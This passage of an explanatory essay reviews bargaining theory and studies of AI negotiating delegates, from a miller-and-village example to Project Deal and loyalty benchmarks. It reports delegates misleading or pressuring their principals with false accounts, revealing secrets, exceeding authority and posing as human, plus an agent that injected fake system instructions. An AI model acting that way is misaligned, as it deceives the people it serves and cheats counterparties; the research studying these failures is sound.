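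Other cases can be much worse than the village's. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the two sides' values are independent, the best scheme always captures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases barely more. Earlier results had shown only that the worst case lay between 32% and 74%. But the best scheme depends on how likely each value is, which real bargainers may not know. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that language models trained for this kind of bargaining also left some gains unrealised.

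### More traders and more issues

Among other things, the theorem assumes that every value within each side's range is possible. If the miller's limit can only be 1,000 or 4,000 and the village's can only be 0 or 3,000, a fixed price of 2,000 secures every worthwhile sale. The slides *efficient bilateral trade* list other exceptions, including markets with many traders. If ten landowners could each sell a suitable strip, none could safely exaggerate much, because the village would buy from someone else. Delegates could help by finding more people to trade with, though not if the dike can only cross the miller's land.

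Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) showed that linking many decisions can reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose the village and the miller are bargaining over 100 similar strips, and everyone knows that each strip has an even chance of being valuable to the miller. The mediator lets him label exactly 50 as valuable. He can't claim that every strip is valuable, so he does best to pick the ones he most wants to keep. The village gets its own quota.

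Some labels will be wrong, because the true number is rarely exactly 50. But it is typically within about five of 50, an error of 5% of the strips. With 10,000 strips the typical error falls to 0.5%, and the lost gains shrink towards zero as the number of strips grows.

Quotas depend on the decisions being similar and independent, and on the mediator knowing roughly how often each value occurs. A deal over one strip and one weir doesn't meet these conditions. Combining the two may still help, because mending the weir may be worth more to the miller than it costs the village, but he can exaggerate about both. Quotas would suit two companies that trade every day better than a village that builds one dike. Delegates could make quotas practical, since few people would want to haggle over 100 items themselves.

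### Outside money and advance agreements

A subsidy would solve the village's problem, but it would have to average 2,000 coins per negotiation, as much as all the possible gains from trade. It would add only about 313 coins to the gains that the best unsubsidised scheme already secures. The miller and the village would receive the money, so it wouldn't be wasted, but a sponsor would have to be willing to provide it. The two sides could also cheat the sponsor. If the miller reported a limit of 0 and the village reported 12,000, they would collect 12,000 coins and could split them. Two AI delegates could probably arrange this faster than their principals.

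The miller and the village could fund the scheme themselves if they joined before they knew what the land was worth to them. Each would expect to gain 2,000 coins, so each could pay a fee of 1,000 and still expect to gain 1,000. The theorem assumes people can refuse to take part after learning their own value, so it doesn't rule this out. A miller who knew that his limit was above about 7,100 coins would refuse to pay the fee. A delegate service might charge a subscription that covered many future deals, but it would have to stop subscribers from opting out of the deals that looked bad for them.

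Real people may also do better than the theorem suggests. It assumes that they are indifferent to risk, but Garratt and Pycia find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two sides can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, and think realistic levels of risk aversion can be sufficient. People who dislike lying would also complete more sales than the theorem allows. A delegate that only tried to earn its principal as much money as possible on average might therefore miss some deals that two cautious or honest people would have made.

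### Disclosure that the other side can check

People sometimes hide information because the other side could use it later. An inventor has to show investors how a device works, but once they know, they may not need to pay for it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides' delegates negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, hardware designed to hide its contents even from whoever runs the machine.

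The inventor's delegate reveals the invention there. The investor's delegate inspects it and offers a price within a budget the investor set in advance. If both delegates accept, the system releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything, and the investor learns nothing. Suppose the invention would be worth 100 with the investor's backing, and the inventor could earn 40 from it without the investor. In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the delegates split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. Without the protection, the inventor would reveal nothing and earn 40.

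This assumes that the investor's delegate can tell what the invention is worth by inspecting it, and that both delegates are faithful. Budget limits can contain some of their mistakes. The hardware also has to be secure, and Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, note that researchers have demonstrated several ways to attack it. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting a valuable secret among machines from different providers. By their formula, if three providers had to collude and each had a 50% chance of being caught, theft would be profitable only if the secret was worth more than 21 times the penalty.

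Deletion doesn't always benefit both sides. Schlegel and Sun describe a shopkeeper who offers the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer values it equally on both days, at an amount between 0 and 1 that the shopkeeper doesn't know. If the shopkeeper remembers who bought on the first day, he will charge them more on the second, so some customers don't buy on the first day. He earns 0.45 on average if he remembers and 0.50 if he forgets. But the customer's average gain works out at 0.325 if the shopkeeper remembers and 0.25 if he forgets, because remembering forces him to set a lower first price to attract customers who would otherwise wait. In this example, forgetting slightly reduces the total gain.

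Full disclosure isn't always best. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes one market in which two AI agents achieved the largest possible total gain when they had partial information about each other's values. They achieved 75% of that gain with full information and 50% with the least information. This is a single selected example, so it doesn't show how often extra information reduces the gain.

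Checked disclosure is most useful when a value depends on facts that somebody can inspect. The village could let the miller's delegate read an engineer's estimate of what a longer route would cost. The mill's accounts could show how much income the strip brings in. But the miller may also be fond of the land, and no document can prove how many coins that is worth to him. Letting the village's delegate inspect the memory of the miller's delegate wouldn't prove it either, because the miller would then have a reason to exaggerate to his own delegate. Forethought accepts that people will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator. It hopes to design systems in which this seldom helps them, or in which they can't easily tell when it would.

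## Do AI delegates reach better deals?

AI delegates can capture almost all the available gains in a simple bargaining game, but evidence that people do better with a delegate than without one is still weak. In the experiments, researchers also told the delegates exactly what every outcome was worth, which people in real negotiations often can't do.

### Trading chips with an AI's help

The most direct test comes from Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*. They recruited 324 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three, and analysed the 243 whose whole group finished. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one at random to make the trade.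 After nine turns, players earned a bonus based on how much the value of their chips had risen.

Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could take any turn without the AI, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

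For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used 72 groups that had played without AI in an earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026). Those groups captured 53.7% of the largest possible joint surplus, and language models in that study did about as well as people. With better instructions, simulated groups of three AI players reached 59.5%. Zhu and colleagues call this superhuman, though the lead is only about six percentage points.

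| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of possible surplus captured, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Proposals made with the AI's help | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |

The remaining 21.4% of players wanted no AI at all.

Each estimate in the first row has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the delegate's effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Testing three kinds of help also makes it more likely that at least one will show a striking result by chance. When Zhu and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value for the delegate rose from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They still call the gain significant in their abstract, but in their results section they call it suggestive, which seems more accurate.

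The estimate also seems too high when compared with the simulations, where replacing all three people with AI raised the captured surplus by only 5.8 points. Merely offering people a delegate, which they used for about half of their proposals, apparently raised it by 8.4 points. The higher figure could be due to chance, or the earlier groups may have differed from the new ones even though Zhu and colleagues matched the recruitment, pay and rules.

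Players who never used the delegate for a proposal also seemed to benefit when it was available. They each captured 21.8% of the possible surplus, compared with 17.9% for players in the earlier groups, an increase of 21.6%. If the delegate caused this, it was making better offers to everyone and not exploiting the people who bargained for themselves. But the p-value is 0.054, or 0.16 after correction. These players also chose not to use the AI, and Zhu and colleagues warn that good bargainers may have been more likely to make that choice.

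### Do people filter out good proposals?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. The same model powered all three kinds of help, but people could ignore or weaken the advisor's and coach's suggestions. Players who asked the advisor for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of players with a coach changed their offer after getting its comments. When responding to someone else's offer, coached players kept their original decision 96% of the time.

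Some evidence fits this account. In games with an advisor, accepted trades that began with the AI's help created an average joint surplus of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades people proposed alone. The gaps in the other games were smaller and could have been due to chance.

However, the filter doesn't explain most of the delegate's lead over the advisor. Players accepted almost the same number of AI-assisted trades in both kinds of game (160 with the delegate and 158 with the advisor), and these trades were almost equally good. But the offers people made by themselves led to more trades when a delegate was available, and each trade created more surplus. By the averages Zhu and colleagues report, this difference accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap in total surplus between the two kinds of game.

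People may have become bolder after seeing the delegates' larger trades, although the advisor's suggestions produced similar trades without this effect. Time pressure may also have mattered. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took about ten seconds to respond, which left people with an advisor less time to think, while the delegate could simply act.

It is easier to show that people are reluctant to delegate than to show what they lose by it. Players who preferred the advisor often mentioned control, and one wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Zhu and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could adjust its output. Players who trusted AI more at the start also used it more.

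The reluctance may also have been sensible. The instructions deliberately didn't mention that the AI traded better than most people, and players had only one game to judge each kind of help. Players who never let the delegate propose also earned slightly more than those who did, so refusing it didn't clearly hurt anyone. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing people the AI's record or letting a delegate act unless the person it represents objects within a short period.

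They also point out that a cautious one-for-one swap can show good faith. Showing good faith gains a player nothing in a nine-turn game with strangers, but it might be very valuable to neighbours who will bargain again next year.

### How close do AI negotiators come to the theoretical best?

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) has AI agents play a bargaining game without people and compares their play with the game's equilibrium. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each side's payoff shrinks every round by a known percentage between 10% and 60%.

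In the main experiment, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in total. Liang and Xu grouped the models into three tiers. The strongest tier was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The middle tier was GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-32B, and the weakest was GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

| | Strongest | Middle | Weakest | Equilibrium |
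|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Possible surplus captured, ignoring delay | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Possible surplus captured, counting delay | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 96.4% |
| Average number of rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Deals that lost money for one side | 0% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 0% |

When delay carries no penalty, the strongest models reach deals that leave almost no room for improvement. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on bargaining with private information, because here even a buyer with low demand gains from trading. The buyer's private information affects only how much to order and how the surplus is split.

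The quantity still matters. The best order is about 80 units when demand is high, which creates a joint surplus of roughly $2,160, and 40 units when demand is low, which creates roughly $960. An order of 60 units would lose about $370 of the surplus in either case, yet AI sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average. In equilibrium, the seller opens with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and a low-demand buyer replies with a smaller order that the seller accepts. The AI agents usually settled on a good quantity, but they took longer to reach it.

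Excluding losses from delay, badly chosen terms caused 63% of the lost surplus and failed talks caused 24%. The rest came from deals that left one side worse off than no deal, even though the instructions forbade accepting a loss. GPT-4o-mini made such deals 36% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20% of the time, and these were the only two models that didn't reason at length before answering. Most of the errors were buyers paying more than they could expect to earn from resale, which a simple calculation outside the model could catch.

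Delay destroyed much more of the surplus than bad terms did. Even when each extra round reduced both sides' payoffs by only 10%, the agents kept 75% of the possible surplus, compared with 97.5% in equilibrium. Some of the delay came from the agents competing over how to split the surplus, since holding out can earn one side more while shrinking the total. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, agreement took 0.43 rounds longer than when the roles were reversed, and the seller earned $931 instead of $680.

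How much this matters outside the experiment depends on how much time and effort each round takes. Two AI delegates can exchange offers in seconds, so a few extra rounds over the miller's land would be almost no burden. They would be a heavy burden if the village council had to meet before every reply. Liang and Xu treat their figures for delay as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses. When they removed all mention of delay costs from the instructions, negotiations became longer but captured about as much surplus as before.

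The agents with the stronger bargaining position also gave away surplus that they would have kept in equilibrium. In theory, the side that loses less by waiting should get most of the surplus. When each round of delay reduced the buyer's gain by 60% and the seller's by 10%, the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus, but AI buyers received 40%. With the rates reversed, they received 71% instead of 91%. The agents' tendency to split the surplus more evenly didn't reduce the total, but a patient principal might object to it.

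The choice of model also affected how buyer and seller split the surplus. When models bargained with their own copies, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max did especially poorly as a seller against other companies' strongest models, keeping only 27% of the surplus. Its sales also realized less of the possible surplus, 92% to 94%, compared with more than 98% when GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro sold to it. These figures all come from one set of instructions, so they may reflect the prompt as much as differences between the companies.

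### Warm and dominant negotiators

In February 2025, researchers at MIT led a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the 180,098 negotiations that resulted, about 116,000 of them in the final round. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which the organisers told to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that differences in performance would come from the participants' instructions.

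In the final, each agent faced every other agent in both roles, negotiating the price of a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. With the chair, one side's gain was the other's loss. Each contract covered several issues, and the two sides cared about them to different degrees, so the agents could increase the total value by trading concessions. Another language model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. An agent could score high on both.

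| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Somewhat less often |
| Total value created, all contract talks | Higher | No clear effect |
| Total value created, when there was a deal | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Agent's own points, when there was a deal | Lower | Higher |

Warmth therefore increased the total by preventing failure, not by improving the contracts. Agents reached a deal in only 68% of the chair talks, 69% of the job talks and 63% of the rental talks. A failed rental negotiation left each side with 500 points. Vaccaro and colleagues' averages imply that a successful one gave the two sides about 5,500 points combined, so each failure reduced their combined score by roughly 4,500.

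Warm agents reached deals more often, so they earned more for themselves overall despite getting slightly worse terms in those deals. In the price talks, however, dominant agents claimed more even with failures included. But MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents often walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent whose creator told it to use ruthless tactics. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible, did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

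Participants didn't anticipate this. After receiving feedback on their first-round results, they made their agents colder and more dominant, on average, for the final. If people who delegate real negotiations do the same, they may reach fewer deals than they could have.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", owed its success to preparation. Its instructions told it to work through its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation and hide these notes from the other side. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent messages that looked like system instructions and asked its opponent to list its offers from opening to final. It was among the best at claiming value, but the trick mainly moved value from one side to the other. The trick also reveals private information, which earlier sections treated as an obstacle, but in a way that no principal would have agreed to.

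The organisers didn't assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways, so the results don't prove that adding friendly phrases to a prompt will produce more deals. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has to keep negotiating.

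The failure rate may be due more to the instructions and the games than to the model. The three weakest models Liang and Xu tested, which included GPT-4o-mini, reached a deal 97% of the time with neutral instructions. But those agents got nothing if talks failed, while the competition's agents had a fallback.

### Which results will date?

Newer systems have surpassed every model in these experiments, and none of the three studies tested models from late 2026. Results that depend on calculation are probably the most out of date. Liang and Xu's strongest models already made no loss-making deals when they bargained with copies of themselves, and only three such deals occurred in 1,440 negotiations between different companies' models. The trick behind "Inject+Voss" may also work less well on newer models, but none of these studies tested that.

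Better models won't necessarily agree faster. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest, although giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations. People's wish to keep control may not change much, though it could weaken as they see delegates do well or grow as the stakes rise.

### What if people don't know what they want?

All three studies gave negotiators a precise value for every outcome, using chip values, a profit formula or a table of points. This lets researchers measure joint surplus, but it doesn't test whether a delegate can find out what its principal wants, which is one of its hardest jobs. *PieArena*, a test that includes negotiations between AI and people, uses more realistic cases from business-school courses but still ranks negotiators by their payoffs.

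Suppose the miller tells his delegate that a mended weir is worth 500 coins to him, and the village can mend it for 400. If the village mends it in exchange for 500 coins off the price of his land, the deal seems to create a surplus of 100. But if the repair turns out to be worth only 200 to him, the deal loses 200 coins of value overall. Both delegates would still have reported a good deal, and a more skilful negotiator would only have made the same mistake sooner.

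Games with assigned values may also exaggerate the harm done by human interference. The AI advisor already knows what the chips are worth to the trader, so the trader can't correct a misunderstanding about their value by editing its proposal. The miller, however, might reject a proposal because it has made him realise that he cares about the view from the mill. His veto would then be useful, and a delegate that acted without one would be riskier than we would expect from the chip game.

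The games are most informative about goods with a clear money value, such as stock that a shop buys to resell. Even there, a company may struggle to work out what a purchase is worth, as Bryan's carmaker example showed. Trades in people's real belongings, as in Anthropic's Project Deal, are closer to the miller's situation, but researchers can't look up the joint surplus in a table, as they can in the games.

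These experiments could understate what delegates can do because they make the parties bargain, which leaves out deals that would otherwise never happen because negotiating costs too much. Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, many of which would not justify a human negotiator's time. Without an AI delegate, contracts like these might not be negotiated at all, so even a mediocre bargainer could increase the total gains from bargaining. The accounts of Walmart's system in these studies don't include how much the suppliers gained.

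## Do AI delegates serve the people they represent?

AI delegates can find trading partners and close deals with little guidance, but a weaker delegate gets worse terms, and the person it acts for may not notice. Many delegates also reveal information they should keep secret, and some give the people they represent a false account of the negotiation.

### A market run by Claude

In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings for them (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Each of the 69 volunteers, all from the San Francisco office, received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their delegate to behave. The delegates then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack, an office messaging platform, without consulting the volunteers.

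Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. They learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after completing a survey.

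For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. These estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they could be too high if Opus was better at spotting good opportunities.

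The price gaps only moved money between colleagues. But Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, which may have created some additional value.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, rated their deals about as fair as people represented by Opus did. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, Haiku deals averaged 4.06 and Opus deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result after seeing what each model had bought and sold for them.

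Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with worse delegates might not realise they are losing out. That is plausible, but the comparison is small. At least 20 of the 28 participants would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be distinguishable from chance, so the comparison could have missed a moderate preference. On the other hand, these participants saw the results of all four markets, whereas ordinary customers would see only one and have even less reason to suspect that another delegate could have got $65 for the bike.

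People who asked their AI delegates to bargain hard didn't get detectably better results. They were not significantly more likely to sell their goods, and they didn't pay less for what they bought. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and the difference in sale price was no longer significant after Anthropic adjusted for this. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

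The participants were also unusual because they had volunteered, worked for the company that made the delegates, and were trading with colleagues. One told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Strangers or companies would probably try harder to exploit a delegate's weaknesses.

The short interviews also caused problems. One delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He couldn't refuse it because the experiment gave nobody a final say. Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend using delegates this way in practice. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

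### How much does a delegate know about its principal?

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured the misunderstandings directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well each delegate understood the person it represented.

When Anthropic compared the books two at a time, the delegates put them in the same order as their principals 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the delegates were still wrong about almost two in five pairs. The market fell short of the best possible result mostly because delegates lacked information about people, not because they traded badly.

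According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a news report in Chinese, some of the more cooperative delegates also knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that everyone would get a book. Delegates instructed to be ruthless did slightly better for their principals.

It is hard to say whether the cooperative delegates were disloyal. Many people would happily take their second choice so that a colleague got something to read, but they might want to decide that themselves. The question is more serious when a delegate negotiates somebody's salary. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the other side.

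### Does delegation even out bargaining skill?

If everyone could use the same expert negotiator, people who bargain badly might catch up with those who bargain well. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, tested this by asking people to write instructions for AI delegates that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 by trading it in, and the buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants wrote instructions for both roles and could try them out as often as they liked. They all had the same information and were all told to get as much of the surplus as possible.

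The results still varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the delegates had no information about these traits. The wording of the instructions explained 63%. So people's traits evidently affected the instructions they wrote, which in turn affected the price.

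Imas and colleagues found that some of the differences between groups ran in the opposite direction when people bargained in person than when they used AI delegates. They call the ability to instruct a delegate well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality. In the experiment, $2,000 of surplus earned a bonus of only $2, so people might write more careful instructions when selling a real car.

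In this study, the instructions mattered a great deal and better models made little difference. Project Deal found nearly the reverse, a tension Anthropic acknowledges. One possible reason is that Anthropic prepared the delegates' instructions from interviews, which may have evened out differences in people's skill at writing them. It also tested only one feature of the instructions, whether they asked for aggressive bargaining. Bargaining style did matter in the MIT competition, where Vaccaro and colleagues had participants write their own instructions.

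If this explanation is right, a good interview could help people who are bad at writing instructions, but it wouldn't help those who can't afford the best model.

### Can a delegate keep a secret?

Suppose the miller's delegate tells the village that the miller would accept as little as 2,000 coins for his strip of land. The village would have paid up to 6,000, but now has no reason to offer more than 2,000. At that price, the miller gains nothing from the sale. A test that counted only deals or joint surplus would still record a success, because the land changes hands and the joint surplus is still 4,000 coins.

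SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test that first appeared in July 2026, is designed to catch this kind of failure. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes its 1,764 scenarios, which include refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each scenario gives the delegate the worst terms its principal would accept, and specifies which better offers it may accept alone and which need approval first. A fixed program plays the other side. If the delegate reveals its principal's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and never improves on it.

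Liu bases the test on the duties that human agents owe their principals under American law. A delegate passes a scenario if it reaches the right outcome without accepting terms worse than its principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. In a tenth of the scenarios no acceptable deal exists, so the right outcome is to walk away.

Liu first wrote a simple rule-following delegate to check that the test was fair. The delegate passed 92% of the scenarios and captured 70% of the gains available to its principal. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the delegate captured none of those gains.

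The 17 language models that Liu tested passed between 6% and 75% of the scenarios:

| What the delegate did | Lowest rate among the models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed the principal's limit | 2% | 80% |
| Accepted terms worse than the limit | 1% | 26% |
| Made a deal or shared a document without the required approval | 2% | 23% |

All but one of the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one scenario, an internet provider offered a customer a credit of $140. Her delegate asked for $165, but threatened a formal complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The provider then gave her exactly $145.

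48% of the deals broke at least one of the three duties. When a principal changed the limit partway through, 13% of the deals delegates made afterward met only the old limit. Instructions hidden in the other side's messages caused further breaches.

These results probably understate how well the best delegates perform. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, none of them especially large, and kept their reasoning off or low. The scripted opponent is also harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they learn it. Losing all the gains is therefore close to a worst case, but a principal cannot know in advance how ruthless the other side will be.

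### What changes when the principal takes part?

Most tests give the delegate a description of what its principal wants, then allow no further contact between them. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared this setup with one where the delegate could consult its principal during the negotiation and needed consent for the final deal. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. A language model played the principal, which could talk to the delegate but couldn't see its messages to the other side.

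The study also included two less active kinds of principal. One answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The other discussed the negotiation properly at the start and then replied in the same passive way.

| | No principal present | Passive throughout | Active only at the start | Active throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the principal's payoff | – | −0.3% | +7.0% | +13.7% |
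| Delegate misled or pressured its principal | not possible | 8.6% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Delegate misled or pressured the other side, or went beyond the agreed subject | 2.6% | about 4% | about 4% | 5.5% |

Delegates with an active principal bargained harder, making five offers per negotiation on average instead of about three and usually making smaller concessions. Payoffs rose most in a game about the price of a single good (36%) and one about splitting $100 (26%). Payoffs barely changed in two games where both sides could gain by swapping items they valued differently. The principal's involvement therefore seems mainly to have helped delegates win a larger share from the other side.

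Delegates sometimes appeared tough by overstating how firm their principals' demands were. In one negotiation, the principal described a target as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the delegate told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Delegates turned flexible wishes into fixed demands in 17% of negotiations with an active principal and 3% of those without one. This had little connection with whether they got a better deal.

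The delegates' false reports to their principals are more worrying. One delegate pushed its principal to accept a price by claiming that the seller would go no lower, although the seller had never said so. Another promised to make a counter-offer, accepted the existing offer instead, and blamed "the system". Such behaviour did not improve payoffs, and much of it may have come from confusion rather than strategy.

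Pan and colleagues say that misconduct towards the principal emerges when a principal is present, but this is partly true by definition, because a delegate can't mislead someone who isn't there. Misconduct towards the other side also rises when a principal is present, and that rise is a better test of whether presence changes behaviour. Longer negotiations explain about a third of it.

Rates also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its principal in 50% of negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Another GPT-5.6 model judged the transcripts, so comparisons between companies need some caution. Real people might also question a delegate more sharply than the simulated people did, or pay less attention.

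### The cost of being labelled an AI

A loyal and capable delegate may still get worse offers just because people know it is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured this in an experiment with 2,234 people in the United States, with hypotheses registered in advance.

Groups of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two members could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The points steadily lost value, so delay hurt everyone. Every player was a person, but each player's screen labelled the other two as human or AI. Nobody knew their own label. The same three people played ten rounds together.

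In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned an average of £0.88 a round and those labelled AI earned £0.73, about 18% less. Players labelled AI were left out of agreements a little more often, but about 71% of the gap came from getting less in the agreements they joined. They earned less even when all three players agreed on the split.

The bias appeared in the first offers. When players labelled human faced both a human and a supposed AI, they offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. The gap in earnings did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

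Godazgar and colleagues expected people to be more generous if they thought an AI was acting for somebody. They told some groups that the AI players were independent and others that people might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.16 for the groups told the AI was independent and £0.15 for the others. There is little sign that mentioning the person helps, though the experiment can't quite rule out a modest benefit.

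People may have offered less because they expected an AI to settle for less, or because they didn't care about treating it fairly. The players in this game also couldn't talk, whereas a real delegate might be able to win people over by talking. Zhu and colleagues found an advantage for delegates in their chip-trading game, but it might have been smaller if players had been able to see who was using AI.

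### What do the safeguards cost?

Requiring delegates to disclose that they are AI would help keep people from mistaking them for humans. One Project Deal delegate, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, wrote that life had been busy because of "moving into my new place". Everyone in that market knew the delegates were AI, but a stranger might have believed it. However, disclosure protects the other side at the principal's expense, because delegates labelled as AI get worse results, by about 18% in Godazgar's game. The loss may be smaller when both sides send delegates, since no person is there to react to the label, but the experiment didn't test this.

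Limits on a delegate's authority can prevent unauthorised deals. Liu tried three safeguards on one fairly small model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. Ordinary software that checked binding actions against the principal's instructions stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements. But it didn't read the delegate's messages, so the delegate went on revealing secrets, and the share of scenarios the delegate passed did not rise significantly. A checklist of the model's duties made no detectable difference either. The third safeguard, a procedure borrowed from another test of loyalty, reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%. The share of scenarios the model passed fell by seven percentage points, because it missed so many deals that its principal would have wanted.

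A principal could also keep the limit from the delegate so that the delegate can't reveal it. The delegate would then have to check with the principal about every serious offer, which would use up much of the time that delegation is meant to save. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has considered having users sign a document setting out the delegate's task and the rules it must follow. This would make it easier to show that a delegate had exceeded its authority, but somebody would have to update the document whenever the principal's wishes changed.

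Principals who must approve a deal before it is signed can stop a bad one, but only if they pay attention and have accurate information. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, principals who left everything to the delegate gained nothing from having a veto. Even attentive principals had to rely on the delegate's account of what the other side had said. Letting them read the original messages would make false reports easier to catch, but would give them more to read.

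Frequent requests for approval can also defeat their purpose, because people sometimes stop paying attention to them, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* observes. Anthropic's coding tool therefore lets users review and approve a whole plan before work begins. A similar approach might help in bargaining, since a proper conversation at the start produced about half the payoff gain that Pan and colleagues found with constant involvement. It didn't reduce false reports, though, and it can miss something important. Project Deal's interview evidently didn't prevent the purchase of a second snowboard, but a single question before the sale probably would have.

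## What would make the resulting agreements hold?

Suppose the miller sells his strip of land to the village for 4,000 coins, half on signing and half when the dike is finished. Once the dike stands, the village can keep the remaining 2,000 coins by breaking the agreement. Better bargaining wouldn't have prevented this, because the temptation arises after the bargaining is over.

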